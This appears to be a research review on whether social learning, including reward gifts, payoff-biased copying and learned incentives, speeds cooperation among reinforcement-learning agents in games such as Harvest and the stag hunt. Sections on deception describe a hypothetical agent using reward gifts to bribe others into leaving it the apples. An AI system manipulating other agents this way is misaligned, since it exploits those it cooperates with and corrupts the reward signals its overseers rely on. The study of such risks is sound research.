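# Does social learning speed up cooperation between artificial agents, and do its benefits survive the risk of deception?

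## What is the claim about social learning, and how would one test it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents share an environment and each improves its behaviour by trial and error. When their interests partly conflict, the agents often end up worse off than if each had pursued its own interest a little less. One proposed remedy is social learning, which is any process in which what one agent learns depends on other agents in some way beyond their sharing an environment. For example, an agent may watch its neighbours, copy the ones that do well, or receive rewards from them. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, reviewed the early work and concluded that social learning can bring cooperation much sooner but also gives agents new ways to deceive one another.

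### Ten agents and a field of apples

The usual test case is a game called Harvest. In Lupu and Precup's version, from *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ten agents move around a grid and eat apples, each worth one point. Each agent sees only a limited area in front of it. Apples grow back only near other apples, and more slowly when fewer are left. If the agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back there until the episode (one play-through of 1,000 steps) ends and the field resets. The group does best if every agent leaves some apples uneaten, but any single agent does better in the short term by eating the next one.

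The points are the agent's reward, the number its learning algorithm is designed to increase. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent learns by changing its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In this game, each agent updates its own policy from its own reward, with no central trainer. This is called decentralised learning.

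The apple field is a common-pool resource: a shared, regrowing stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. Fisheries, groundwater and grazing land are the familiar cases outside the laboratory. The field also poses a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are better off if all cooperate. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect (the customary word for the selfish choice). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs:

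- T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator: 4
- R, the reward for mutual cooperation: 3
- P, the punishment for mutual defection: 1
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector: 0

Because T > R > P > S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues call the two motives for defecting greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). They count a game as a social dilemma if it has at least one of these motives and if mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, being exploited, and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S).

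An agent in Harvest cooperates by steering away from thin patches over hundreds of steps, not by taking a single action, and it can do so more or less consistently. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. To test whether a game is a social dilemma, they sort trained policies into cooperative and selfish ones, let them play each other, and check whether the payoffs satisfy the inequalities. Their own two games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in pairs, both produced the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet a change to the agents or the environment that encouraged cooperation in one game could discourage it in the other. A payoff table therefore leaves out much of what determines whether learners cooperate, and most of the experiments on speed use games with maps, movement and delay.

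### Harvest, Cleanup and the four measures

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced Harvest under the name "the commons game". The chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 1% per step with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more than four. A thinned patch thus recovers at a tenth of the speed of a full one. Agents can also fire a beam that "tags" any agent it hits, and the tagged agent sits out the next 25 steps. The tagger neither gains nor loses points for this, but does lose a little time aiming.

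The companion game, Cleanup, comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents collect apples in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, and the agent that does it is away from the orchard while the others eat. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual must give something up to supply what everyone will share, whereas Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which cooperating means leaving something alone.

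Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are real dilemmas by fixing some agents' behaviour. In Harvest they barred chosen agents from picking in sparse areas, which forced them to cooperate. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, which made them free-riders. They then plotted what one more cooperator or one more defector would earn for each number of cooperators among the other agents. In both games agents earned more when all cooperated than when all defected, but an individual could still gain by defecting. Unlike in the 2017 game, the beam in their versions fines its target 50 points and takes 1 point from its user, and the target stays in the field.

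A single agent's score tells little about a group, so Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures, which researchers were still using in 2026.

**Efficiency**, or collective return, is the sum of what all agents earn from the environment over an episode. It excludes rewards that agents give each other, because a total that includes these gifts can rise even when the agents pick no more apples. The average return that Lupu and Precup plot does include gifts.

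**Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. It is about 500 for a group that picks steadily through a 1,000-step episode and about 100 for one that strips the field evenly over the first 200 steps. A group that idled for half the episode and then stripped the field would also score well, so the score means little without the return.

**Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

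E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N the number of agents. It equals 1 when all earn the same. When one agent out of ten takes everything, it equals 0.1.

**Peace** is the average number of agents in play at any moment, that is, not sitting out a tag.

### Why agents learning alone cooperate late

An agent that leaves an apple unpicked loses a point now and may gain several later. Reinforcement learners discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of waiting. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the 2017 experiments, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an apple now, and one 500 steps away less than 1%. The learner must also work out which of its earlier actions caused a later abundance or shortage of apples, which Hughes and colleagues identify as one of the two main obstacles to cooperation in such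 games.

Delay cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a single agent that Perolat and colleagues placed alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In a group of ten, any apple that one agent leaves can be picked by the other nine, so the agent loses the benefit of its restraint. Perolat and colleagues argue that even an agent that understood this problem could not solve it by holding back alone, since it would gain nothing and still suffer from the others' overharvesting.

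The presence of other agents also makes learning harder. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too. A policy that responded well to the others' earlier behaviour may respond poorly to their current behaviour. The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) cites a result that the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially as agents are added.

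How much must the future count before self-interested learners will cooperate at all? Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked this out for several small games in which agents learn only from their own experience. In the simplest, cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent is making its best response to the other. If the same two agents meet repeatedly and remember the previous round, they can settle on a cooperative rule called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which cooperates after both made the same choice and defects after they differed. The rule is stable when

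γ > c / (b − c).

Patience helps only when cooperation is productive enough. With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must exceed one half, which is easy to satisfy. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, γ would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot be greater than 1.

A group version of the model is closer to Harvest. Each of k agents can pay into a common pot, which a factor r multiplies before everyone gets an equal share. The factor is high (r_A) while the environment is healthy and lower (r_B) once it has degraded. Each defector raises the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everybody to cooperate. Unconditional cooperation is then stable only if

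k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. Take r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9. The right-hand side comes to 4.35, so four agents can sustain cooperation and five cannot. A group of ten would need a much more productive commons.

Agents that start by defecting may take a long time to reach a cooperative outcome, even when that outcome is stable. In a game with two stable outcomes, one cooperative and one not, Geng and colleagues found that learners switch between them through chance fluctuations in the experience they sample. Part of what looks like slow learning is therefore time spent waiting for such a fluctuation. The rate of switching falls exponentially with the number of samples an agent averages over in each update.

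### Collapse and recovery in 2017

Later researchers compared social learning with a run of ordinary learners that Perolat and colleagues reported. Each agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The agents could not communicate or give rewards, and they did not model each other. Training went through three phases.

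Until about episode 900, the agents were clumsy. They began by wandering at random and eating the apples they came across, and their lack of skill kept apples plentiful. The group's total was close to the highest it would reach. Tagging gained them nothing, so they learned not to do it.

From about episode 900, the agents picked so quickly that the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the field was empty about 500 steps into the episode. The group collected fewer than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

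Recovery began around episode 1,500. With apples scarce, agents learned that tagging a rival left more for themselves, and over time they tagged each other even when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, ending slightly above their starting levels. A tagged agent cannot eat for 25 steps, so constant tagging reduces the number of agents eating to what the field can support. When Perolat and colleagues switched tagging off, agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and final sustainability was considerably lower.

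It is a stretch to call this cooperation. Late in training, an agent that tagged earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium had everyone tagging. The group would have earned the most with seven agents not tagging. On maps where walls made a region easy to guard, the first agent to learn how to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time, and equality dropped. The four measures together suggest a continuing conflict that incidentally preserved the apple trees, but a researcher who looked only at collective return would conclude that the group had solved its problem.

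The timing also depends on the implementation. Lupu and Precup rebuilt the game with ten agents and got the same sequence, but the collapse in their version lasted roughly from episode 1,500 to 3,500. Episode counts from one laboratory therefore can't be used as a benchmark for another.

A different learning algorithm poses a more serious problem for the baseline. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN, in a single run. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method now more common, which adjusts the policy directly from fresh experience. Those agents collapsed and never recovered, however long they trained and across a range of settings. Caftory and colleagues suspect that this happens because PPO agents have only grabbing to learn from once every agent is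 grabbing, whereas DQN keeps a store of older episodes. This explanation is plausible for Harvest but does not easily fit results from a simulated fishery, where Danassis and colleagues found sustainable policies with PPO and none with DDPG, another algorithm that reuses stored experience.

Whether social learning can speed up cooperation depends on the algorithm it is compared with. DQN agents in Harvest eventually learn to cooperate, so social learning can be faster. PPO agents in the same game never do, so the question there is whether social learning produces cooperation at all. Hughes and colleagues had the same problem with another algorithm, whose agents failed to reach good collective outcomes in either Harvest or Cleanup. Their fining beam may have contributed, since a fined agent keeps eating and the group therefore can't escape the collapse by reducing the number of agents that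 eat.

### What Chelărescu claimed

Chelărescu wrote that social learning "can greatly speed-up the emergence of desirable collective behaviour", and named cooperation and the sustainable management of common resources as examples. He added that none of the proposed methods came with any guarantee against deception.

Chelărescu used "social learning" more broadly than usual. In biology, the term refers to an animal learning from what others do, as when fish find food by heading for a cluster of fish already feeding. He extended it to algorithms by which agents change each other's rewards, such as by making gifts from a private budget or learning which behaviour to reward in others. He also listed a method that pays an agent a bonus for influencing its neighbours' actions. This fits his definition badly, since the bonus goes to the influencer and leaves the neighbours' rewards unchanged. He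 conceded that agents that learn by watching experts were slightly different from what he meant.

Three of these processes are worth distinguishing because they differ in how they might speed up cooperation and how they might go wrong.

**Observational learning** is learning by watching what others do and what happens as a result. The observed agent doesn't have to consent. Such learning does not always happen automatically. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learners placed among experts mostly failed to make use of them. The agents had to visit hidden goals in the right order and had no conflict of interest, so the result is relevant to learning speed but doesn't show whether social learning helps agents cooperate.

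**Payoff-biased copying** means adopting the strategy of an agent that appears to earn more. A common rule, which Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, has agent i meet a random agent k and adopt its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i))),

where P_k and P_i are the two agents' recent payoffs and δ sets how strongly the difference counts. With equal payoffs the probability is one half. With δ = 1 and a lead of two points for k, it is about 88%. The formula contains no term for how k came by its payoff, so a strategy that earns well by overharvesting spreads just as readily as one that earns well by restraint.

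**Peer reward** is a reward that one agent gives another and that the recipient's learning algorithm treats as its own. The recipient's total becomes

r_total = r_env + (sum of rewards from peers),

where r_env, the environment reward, is what it gets from the task itself. Peer reward reaches further into the recipient than watching or copying does. An observer can ignore what it sees if following it does not pay. A recipient of peer reward has no such check, because the gift arrives in the very number by which the algorithm judges whether something paid.

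Much of Chelărescu's worry comes from this last mechanism. Researchers had mostly tested it in groups of identical or nearly identical agents. He asked whether a group could go on exchanging incentives safely if one agent competed with the rest but could still reward them, and he left the question open. He considered detecting deceivers by repeatedly testing them, but objected that this would mean deliberately setting up temptations. He also considered punishing agents that pull unfairly ahead, but noted that the punisher would have to tell whether an agent had succeeded honestly or by deception.

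### What counts as deception

Chelărescu took his definitions of deception from research on people and animals. Bond and Robinson (1988) called it a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Whaley (1982) called it a "distortion of perceived reality", caused by hiding the truth or transmitting something false. In Chelărescu's own version, a learning agent deceives when it hides its true intentions or deliberately convinces others that a strategy that is bad for them is in their interest.

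The words "intentions" and "deliberately" are awkward to apply to a neural network trained to collect apples. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the traditional analysis requires a deceiver to cause a false belief on purpose, which excludes species, such as fireflies, that have merely evolved to mislead. Several researchers therefore use "functional deception", which requires only that the sender benefit from a misleading signal. This definition suits artificial agents better because an experimenter can test for it without knowing what the agent intends. Deception here therefore means sending a false or misleading signal that changes another agent's behaviour to the sender's benefit.

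Chelărescu illustrates the danger with Harvest. An agent with an unlimited supply of rewards to give away could reward the others for leaving most of the field unexplored, keep nearly all the apples for itself, and even run the stock down. Agents bribed this way may well be no worse off in total reward, so their loss would appear only in the environment reward. Whether the gifts also mislead depends on whether the recipients, or the people who deployed them, take a reward to mean that the behaviour is good for the task. The case counts as exploitation either way, because one agent gains at the expense of another that cooperates.

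### What "faster" can mean

Just before his claim about speed, Chelărescu lists two benefits, avoiding the tragedy of the commons and reaching a higher collective return, but neither is a measure of time. "Speeds up cooperation" can refer to at least three results, and researchers differ in which they report.

In the literal sense, speeding up cooperation means that a group needs fewer training episodes to reach a given level of cooperation. Lupu and Precup found that under one of their gifting rules, agents reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. It can also mean a higher return at the end of training, which measures how well the group does but not how soon it got there. Or it can mean that the resource lasts longer within an episode. Gupta and colleagues, whose agents include language models, count the rounds until the stock falls below a threshold or the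 first agent starves. They also report the harvest as a share of the largest sustainable yield. A higher share is not always better, since a value above 1 means overharvesting and leads to collapse.

The three do not always improve together, as shown by the fishery experiments of Danassis and colleagues, which recorded all of them. The agents learned to take turns using an arbitrary repeating signal that all of them could see, much as fishermen can all read a calendar. This is not social learning, but the same measures apply. When fish were scarce, the signal widened the range of conditions in which the stock survived, raised total revenue, and cut the number of episodes to convergence by 13% on average. When fish were abundant, training took 14% longer on average with the signal, but revenue was still somewhat higher.

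Survival was the least informative of the three in that experiment. A large enough stock lasts even when every boat fishes at full effort, though catches are poor because they depend on how many fish are left. In the groups of 32 and 64 agents without the signal, the stock first survived in conditions where all the agents were fishing hard, so it lasted without any cooperation.

A fair test of Chelărescu's claim would therefore compare groups with and without one specified kind of social learning, keeping the game, the learning algorithm and the number of agents the same. It would set a level of collective return in advance, count the episodes each group needs to reach and hold that level, and report groups that never do instead of dropping them from the average. It would also report peace and equality, because of how the 2017 agents recovered.

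Testing the other half of his question requires another group with the same social learning, in which one agent uses it to mislead the others. The collective return is an unreliable measure for this group because it includes the deceiver's apples. A researcher would therefore have to report the other agents' environment reward separately and compare it with what they would have earned by learning alone.

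## How do gifts of reward between agents speed up cooperation?

The simplest form of peer reward is the gift. Lupu and Precup introduced a scheme in which agents can give as well as move and turn. Giving immediately provides some reward to other agents nearby. Lupu and Precup did not tell the agents when to give or which behaviour to encourage, because they wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learners would find a use for gifts on their own.

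The experiments used three rules for what an agent loses when it gives a gift. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses exactly what it gives, and it can give as often as it likes. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts the episode with a budget of points that it can only give away. Giving does not reduce its own reward, but it has to stop when the budget runs out. Under the replenishable-budget rule, the budget starts at zero and grows as the agent earns reward from the environment. Gifts received do not add to it, so agents cannot keep refilling each other's budgets.

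### Gifts in Harvest

The ten agents in Lupu and Precup's Harvest were deep Q-networks, like Perolat and colleagues' agents. Each had a gift beam with the same range as its tagging beam. A gift was worth 1 point, the same as an apple, and the agents caught in the beam split it equally. The fixed gift budget was 40 points per episode, and the replenishable one grew by 1 point for every 2 apples picked. Agents could not tell each other apart, so none could repay a particular giver. Lupu and Precup trained each kind of group, and a group without gifts, under four hyperparameter settings (choices about the learning algorithm made before training) and averaged the results.

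All the groups did equally well for about 1,000 episodes. Performance then collapsed between episodes 1,500 and 3,500 for the agents without gifts and both kinds of budgeted agents, by the same amount and for the same length of time. The zero-sum agents' performance dipped slightly, recovered almost at once, and peaked at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

The comparison remains valid even though returns include gifts. Zero-sum gifts cancel out across the group, so the average return equals the number of apples per agent. Budgeted gifts add points, up to 40 per agent under the fixed budget. This gave the budgeted groups a scoring advantage, but they still did no better than agents that could not give gifts.

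No group kept giving gifts. The zero-sum agents' gifts dwindled to almost nothing, and the budgeted agents came to use the gift action mainly to stand still once their budget was empty. If gifts helped, they helped early in training.

### Restraint, or earlier fighting?

A group can avoid the collapse if its agents learn to leave apples unpicked or learn sooner to put each other out of play. Lupu and Precup think both happened.

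The paper's explanation for the fighting starts with how a deep Q-network explores. Early in training it acts mostly at random, so a zero-sum agent keeps firing its gift beam whether or not this increases its reward. It loses a point each time another agent is in range. Tagging the agent in front of it prevents that loss from recurring for 25 steps, which gives it a reason to learn tagging long before apples run short. Since the two beams have the same range, each gift that loses a point also shows the agent how far its tagging beam reaches. A budgeted agent gets much weaker feedback, because its reward from a gift is zero whether the beam hits a neighbour or empty grass.

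The peace curves fit this account well. Peace fell much earlier among the zero-sum agents than in the other groups, and it levelled off at about the time their return peaked. While the other groups were in collapse, the zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as the agents without gifts, yet they had more rivals sitting out, so they must have been aiming better.

The evidence that gifts encourage restraint is thinner. At the same level of peace, the zero-sum groups had higher returns and sustainability than the others, so tagging alone may not explain their lead. Lupu and Precup also ran agents saved at various points in training with both beams switched off. All of them eventually turned greedy and stripped the field, but the zero-sum agents did so later. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup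 conclude that the agents had used gifts to encourage restraint in each other.

The delay looks real, but gifts may not have caused it. An agent whose rivals are often tagged out trains in a less crowded field, where an apple it leaves is more likely to be there when it returns. Early tagging alone could therefore have produced the restraint. The test is also a little artificial, because the agents were not retrained without the beams. Instead, whenever an agent's preferred action was to tag or give, it took its next choice. The experiment also lacks a group in which an agent loses a point for firing the gift beam at a neighbour and the neighbour receives nothing. If that group also avoided the collapse, the gifts would have worked only by penalizing the giver.

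Equality does not help decide between the two accounts. It started very low among the zero-sum agents, many of which gave away more than they picked and had negative totals for much of an episode. Once these agents gathered better and gave less, equality reached the same level in all the groups.

The final peace score was the same in every group too, and no group harvested sustainably when its beams were turned off at the end of training. The zero-sum agents had therefore started sooner on the constant tagging that preserved the apples in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. They may have been somewhat more restrained before that, but they saved the 2,000 episodes mostly by learning to fight faster.

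### How a gift can tip a stag hunt

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied games that are easier to analyse, in which mutual cooperation is already stable but learners tend to settle on something worse. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. If both hunt, each gets 2. A forager gets 1 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts alone is injured and gets −6.

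In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −6. There is no greed in this game, since nobody gains by deserting a fellow hunter, but there is plenty of fear. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging, because neither player can gain by switching alone. If a player thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is the better choice only when

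2p − 6(1 − p) > 1,

which means that p must exceed 7/8. Two learners that start out choosing at random are nowhere near that, so they usually learn to forage.

Wang and colleagues added zero-sum gifts to one-shot games of this kind and proved that the gifts create no new pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomises). An agent that gives g ends up with g less than if it had made the same move and given nothing, because it receives the same gifts from the others either way. Giving is therefore never a best response, so the pure equilibria of the new game are those of the old one, with nobody giving anything.

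So gifts can only affect which equilibrium the learners reach. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues computed these basins for agents that follow the exact gradient of their expected reward, and found that gifts of 10 points enlarged the basin of mutual hunting.

Their explanation is that gifts reduce the risk of hunting. A lone hunter that receives a gift of 10 ends up with 4 instead of −6, which is more than foraging normally yields. In that sense, the gift protects it when its partner forages. But the recipient gets the gift whatever it does, and would have had 11 if it had foraged. Against a forager, foraging is still better by 7 points, and a player still needs to be 7/8 sure that its partner will hunt before hunting is the better choice.

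In the gradient model, in fact, received gifts cannot change what an agent learns, since they add the same amount to the expected payoff of every action. The help has to come from the cost of giving. The model keeps a weight for each of four actions (hunt or forage, with or without a gift), and an action with a higher weight is more likely. Each update changes a weight in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its expected payoff − the agent's average payoff).

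Suppose that two identical agents hunt 60% of the time, forage 20%, hunt and give 10%, and forage and give 10%. Each then meets a hunter 70% of the time, which is less than the 87.5% needed to make hunting worthwhile. Leaving out gifts received, hunting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 and foraging is worth 1. The two giving actions cost 10 points more, which pulls the agent's average down to −1.98. The updates are:

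- hunt: 0.6 × (−0.4 + 1.98) ≈ +0.95
- forage: 0.2 × (1 + 1.98) ≈ +0.60

Hunting gains more weight even though foraging yields more reward. The reward lost on gifts lowers the agent's average enough that both actions beat it, and hunting gets the larger update because the agent hunts more often. Without gifts, agents that hunt 70% of the time have an average reward of 0.02. The weight on hunting then changes by 0.7 × (−0.42) ≈ −0.29 and the weight on foraging by +0.29, so the pair drifts towards foraging.

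The same effect strengthens foraging in agents that mostly forage, but they would have ended up foraging anyway. The gain comes from agents that hunt often, but not often enough to make hunting worthwhile. More agents can fall into this group when hunting alone is more dangerous, because an agent then needs more confidence that others will hunt.

Wang and colleagues then trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the payoffs from experience, in 1,024 runs of each game. The table shows the share of runs that ended in mutual hunting under three different penalties for hunting alone.

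| Payoff for hunting alone | Confidence needed to hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped a lot when the risk was high. The small loss in the low-risk game could be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. The benefit was smaller with more players. When three agents each played with both of the others, gifts raised the share from 7.8% to 12.1%, and with four agents, from 5.1% to 7.4%. Even in the best case for gifts, about four runs in five ended with everyone foraging.

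Deep Q-networks do not use the update rule above, so the reward they lose by giving is not necessarily what helped them. Receiving gifts may matter more for them, because an agent learning from a limited sample can happen to receive gifts just when it tries hunting.

These results also concern a different benefit from the one in Harvest, because Wang and colleagues counted how many runs ended in cooperation, not how many episodes it took. For a pair that would otherwise have foraged forever, a gift makes cooperation possible rather than just faster.

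### When agents do not learn to give

A payment that depended on what the players did would change the best choice in the stag hunt. If a forager had to pay a lone hunter more than 7 points, hunting would be better whatever the partner chose. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied such payments in *Get It in Writing*. One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and if all the others accept it, the payments are automatic. In their prisoner's dilemma, a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5 points makes cooperation the better choice for both players.

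One study compared contracts with gifts in several games, including Harvest. Under the Harvest contract, an agent that eats an apple in a patch with few apples makes a payment that is divided among the others. Gifts could be as large as the contract payments. With four and eight agents, groups that used contracts and were trained by a method designed for contracts earned more than groups that used gifts. With two agents, there was so much room that the game was hardly a dilemma, and agents trained without contracts or gifts did best.

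This result also bears on the 2020 experiment, because Christoffersen and colleagues left out the tagging beam. Their gifting agents therefore had no fighting skill to learn early, and gifts alone did not bring them to the level reached with contracts. The comparison is loose because they trained their agents with PPO, and PPO agents in Harvest may never recover from a collapse even when they can tag.

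The advantage of zero-sum gifts over budgeted ones also disappears in some games that have no tagging beam. Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, tested both rules in repeated two-player games, with gifts of 1 point that the agents could not observe. In the prisoner's dilemma, zero-sum agents soon stopped giving and settled into mutual defection, just like agents without gifts, while budgeted agents cooperated for brief spells. In the stag hunt, zero-sum agents failed to learn to respond to hunting by hunting, while budgeted agents partly succeeded. Budgeted gifts thus did better than zero-sum ones, the reverse of the result in Harvest. One would expect this if the zero-sum rule had helped in Harvest mainly by teaching agents to tag. The study deserves limited weight because the learners ran on simulated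 quantum circuits and performed poorly in Harvest.

Kölle and colleagues may also have used gifts of the wrong size. Their gifts were a tenth the size of those used by Wang and colleagues, who found that riskier stag hunts need larger gifts. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note that researchers had adopted an incentive value of 1 without analysing it, and show that cooperation built on fixed incentives can break down when the scale of the environment's rewards changes.

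Deciding when to give is a hard learning problem in itself. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, point out that an agent needs a rule for every combination of actions in every situation. They remove the decision. Each agent keeps a fixed share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so with n agents it receives

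s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

Willis and colleagues tried this with PPO agents in a version of Harvest called Commons Harvest. They began training with one agent and added the others one by one. The group managed the apples well with up to four agents and collapsed with five to seven. They then lowered s step by step for the seven agents that had already learned to overharvest. With s at 33%, the group's average total was 295 apples. At 29% it was 540, and all five training runs had recovered. So PPO agents can recover from a collapse if each has a large enough stake in what the others collect. But the experimenters set that stake, so the agents did not have to discover that sharing was worthwhile, the step where learned gifts tend to fail.

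Some kinds of giving are hard to learn even when the giver loses nothing. An agent in Harvest that passes over an isolated apple leaves something for the others, but whoever finds the apple cannot tell that it was spared. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) isolates this problem in a small task. Two agents each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one once both doors are open, so the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. The other agent sees only the squares around it, so it cannot tell whether a key it finds was dropped or had been there from the start.

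The agents' interests don't conflict in this task, since an agent has no further use for the key once its own door is open. Yet with every algorithm that Malenfant and Richards first tried, including several designed for cooperative groups, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some learned to almost never drop the key. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not solve the problem.

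Giving each agent a record of its own last action did help, since the agent could combine it with its memory of earlier steps. The recipient still could not see the gift, but the giver could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key. Even so, only agents trained with a plain policy gradient (which makes actions that led to more reward more likely) learned the task, while PPO agents given the same record did not.

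The successful agents were still erratic, partly because the reward from dropping the key depends on a partner that is still learning. Malenfant and Richards added a correction for this to each agent's update. The version that worked best needs only the agent's own policy, not its partner's, and it made success much steadier from one episode to the next. However, it requires specifying in advance which part of the reward is shared.

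## Can agents learn which behaviour to reward in others?

A gift can change another agent's behaviour only after that agent has updated its policy, and the change often becomes noticeable only after many updates over many episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner judges an action by the reward that follows within the same episode. Over that period, giving only reduces the learner's own reward, so it stops giving before it can discover that gifts work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent that takes this delay into account. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), has the agent calculate how a gift alters the recipient's next update and whether the updated recipient brings the giver more reward.

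### A lever and a door

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, the agents start in a room with a lever and a door. The door opens only if one of them pulls the lever. The agent at the door then gets 10 points and the episode ends. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever or for walking to a door that stays shut, so the best possible combined score is 9. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps.

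The table shows what an agent earns in one step from the start position, depending on what the other agent does.

| The other agent | Stand still | Go to the door | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands still | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| goes to the door | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| pulls the lever | 0 | 10 | −1 |

Pulling the lever is worse than standing still in every row, so a selfish agent has no reason to pull it. A gift of more than 1 point for pulling gives it one. If the agent at the door gives 1.5 points, the agent at the lever ends up with 0.5 instead of 0. The giver keeps 8.5 of its 10 points even if the full gift is deducted from its own points. Any gift between 1 and 10 points leaves both agents better off than standing still.

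Yang and colleagues capped gifts at 2 points in this game, so an agent earns at most 1 point from the lever after costs, compared with 10 from the door. Even with the gift, each agent would prefer the other to pull the lever, and the two have to take on different roles during training.

Suppose giving is just another action, as in the gifting experiments. The agents announce their moves before anyone gives, so a gift comes too late to influence the move it rewards. The recipient may pull the lever more often in later episodes, but the giver's update doesn't connect this to the earlier gift.

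### One round of LIO

A LIO agent learns an ordinary policy and, separately, an incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes as input the agent's own observation and the moves the other agents have just chosen, and sets a reward for each of those agents. The rewards range from zero to a fixed cap, so a LIO agent can reward others but cannot punish them. It also cannot reward itself. Training repeats a cycle of four steps.

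All the agents first play an episode. At each step, every agent receives its environment reward plus the gifts from the others.

Each agent then updates its policy from this total, exactly as an ordinary learner would. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ_j for agent j. The new parameters are

θ_j′ = θ_j + β Σ_t G_j(t) ∇ log π_j(a_t | o_t).

In this formula, π_j(a_t | o_t) is the probability that j's policy gave to its action a_t after observing o_t. The gradient ∇ log π_j is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G_j(t) is the discounted reward that j collected from step t onwards, including gifts, and the learning rate β scales the change. An action followed by a large gift therefore becomes more likely.

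In the third step, the agents play a new episode with their updated policies. This episode provides the first evidence of the gifts' effects.

Finally, each giver adjusts its incentive function, whose parameters are η_i. The quantity it tries to increase is

J_i = (i's environment reward in the new episode) − α × (the gifts i made in the first episode),

with both terms discounted over time. The weight α sets how much giving costs. Gifts that i received do not count in J_i, because its policy has already learned from them. Leaving out the cost, the gradient for the incentive function is

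∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ_j (∂θ_j′/∂η_i) × (∂J_i/∂θ_j′).

The first factor measures how j's new policy would have changed if i's gifts had been slightly different. The giver can calculate this because the gifts appear in the update formula, as part of G_j. The second factor measures how much i's environment reward depends on j's new policy. The giver can estimate this from the new episode. The product of the two factors gives the change in gifts that would have made j learn something more useful to i.

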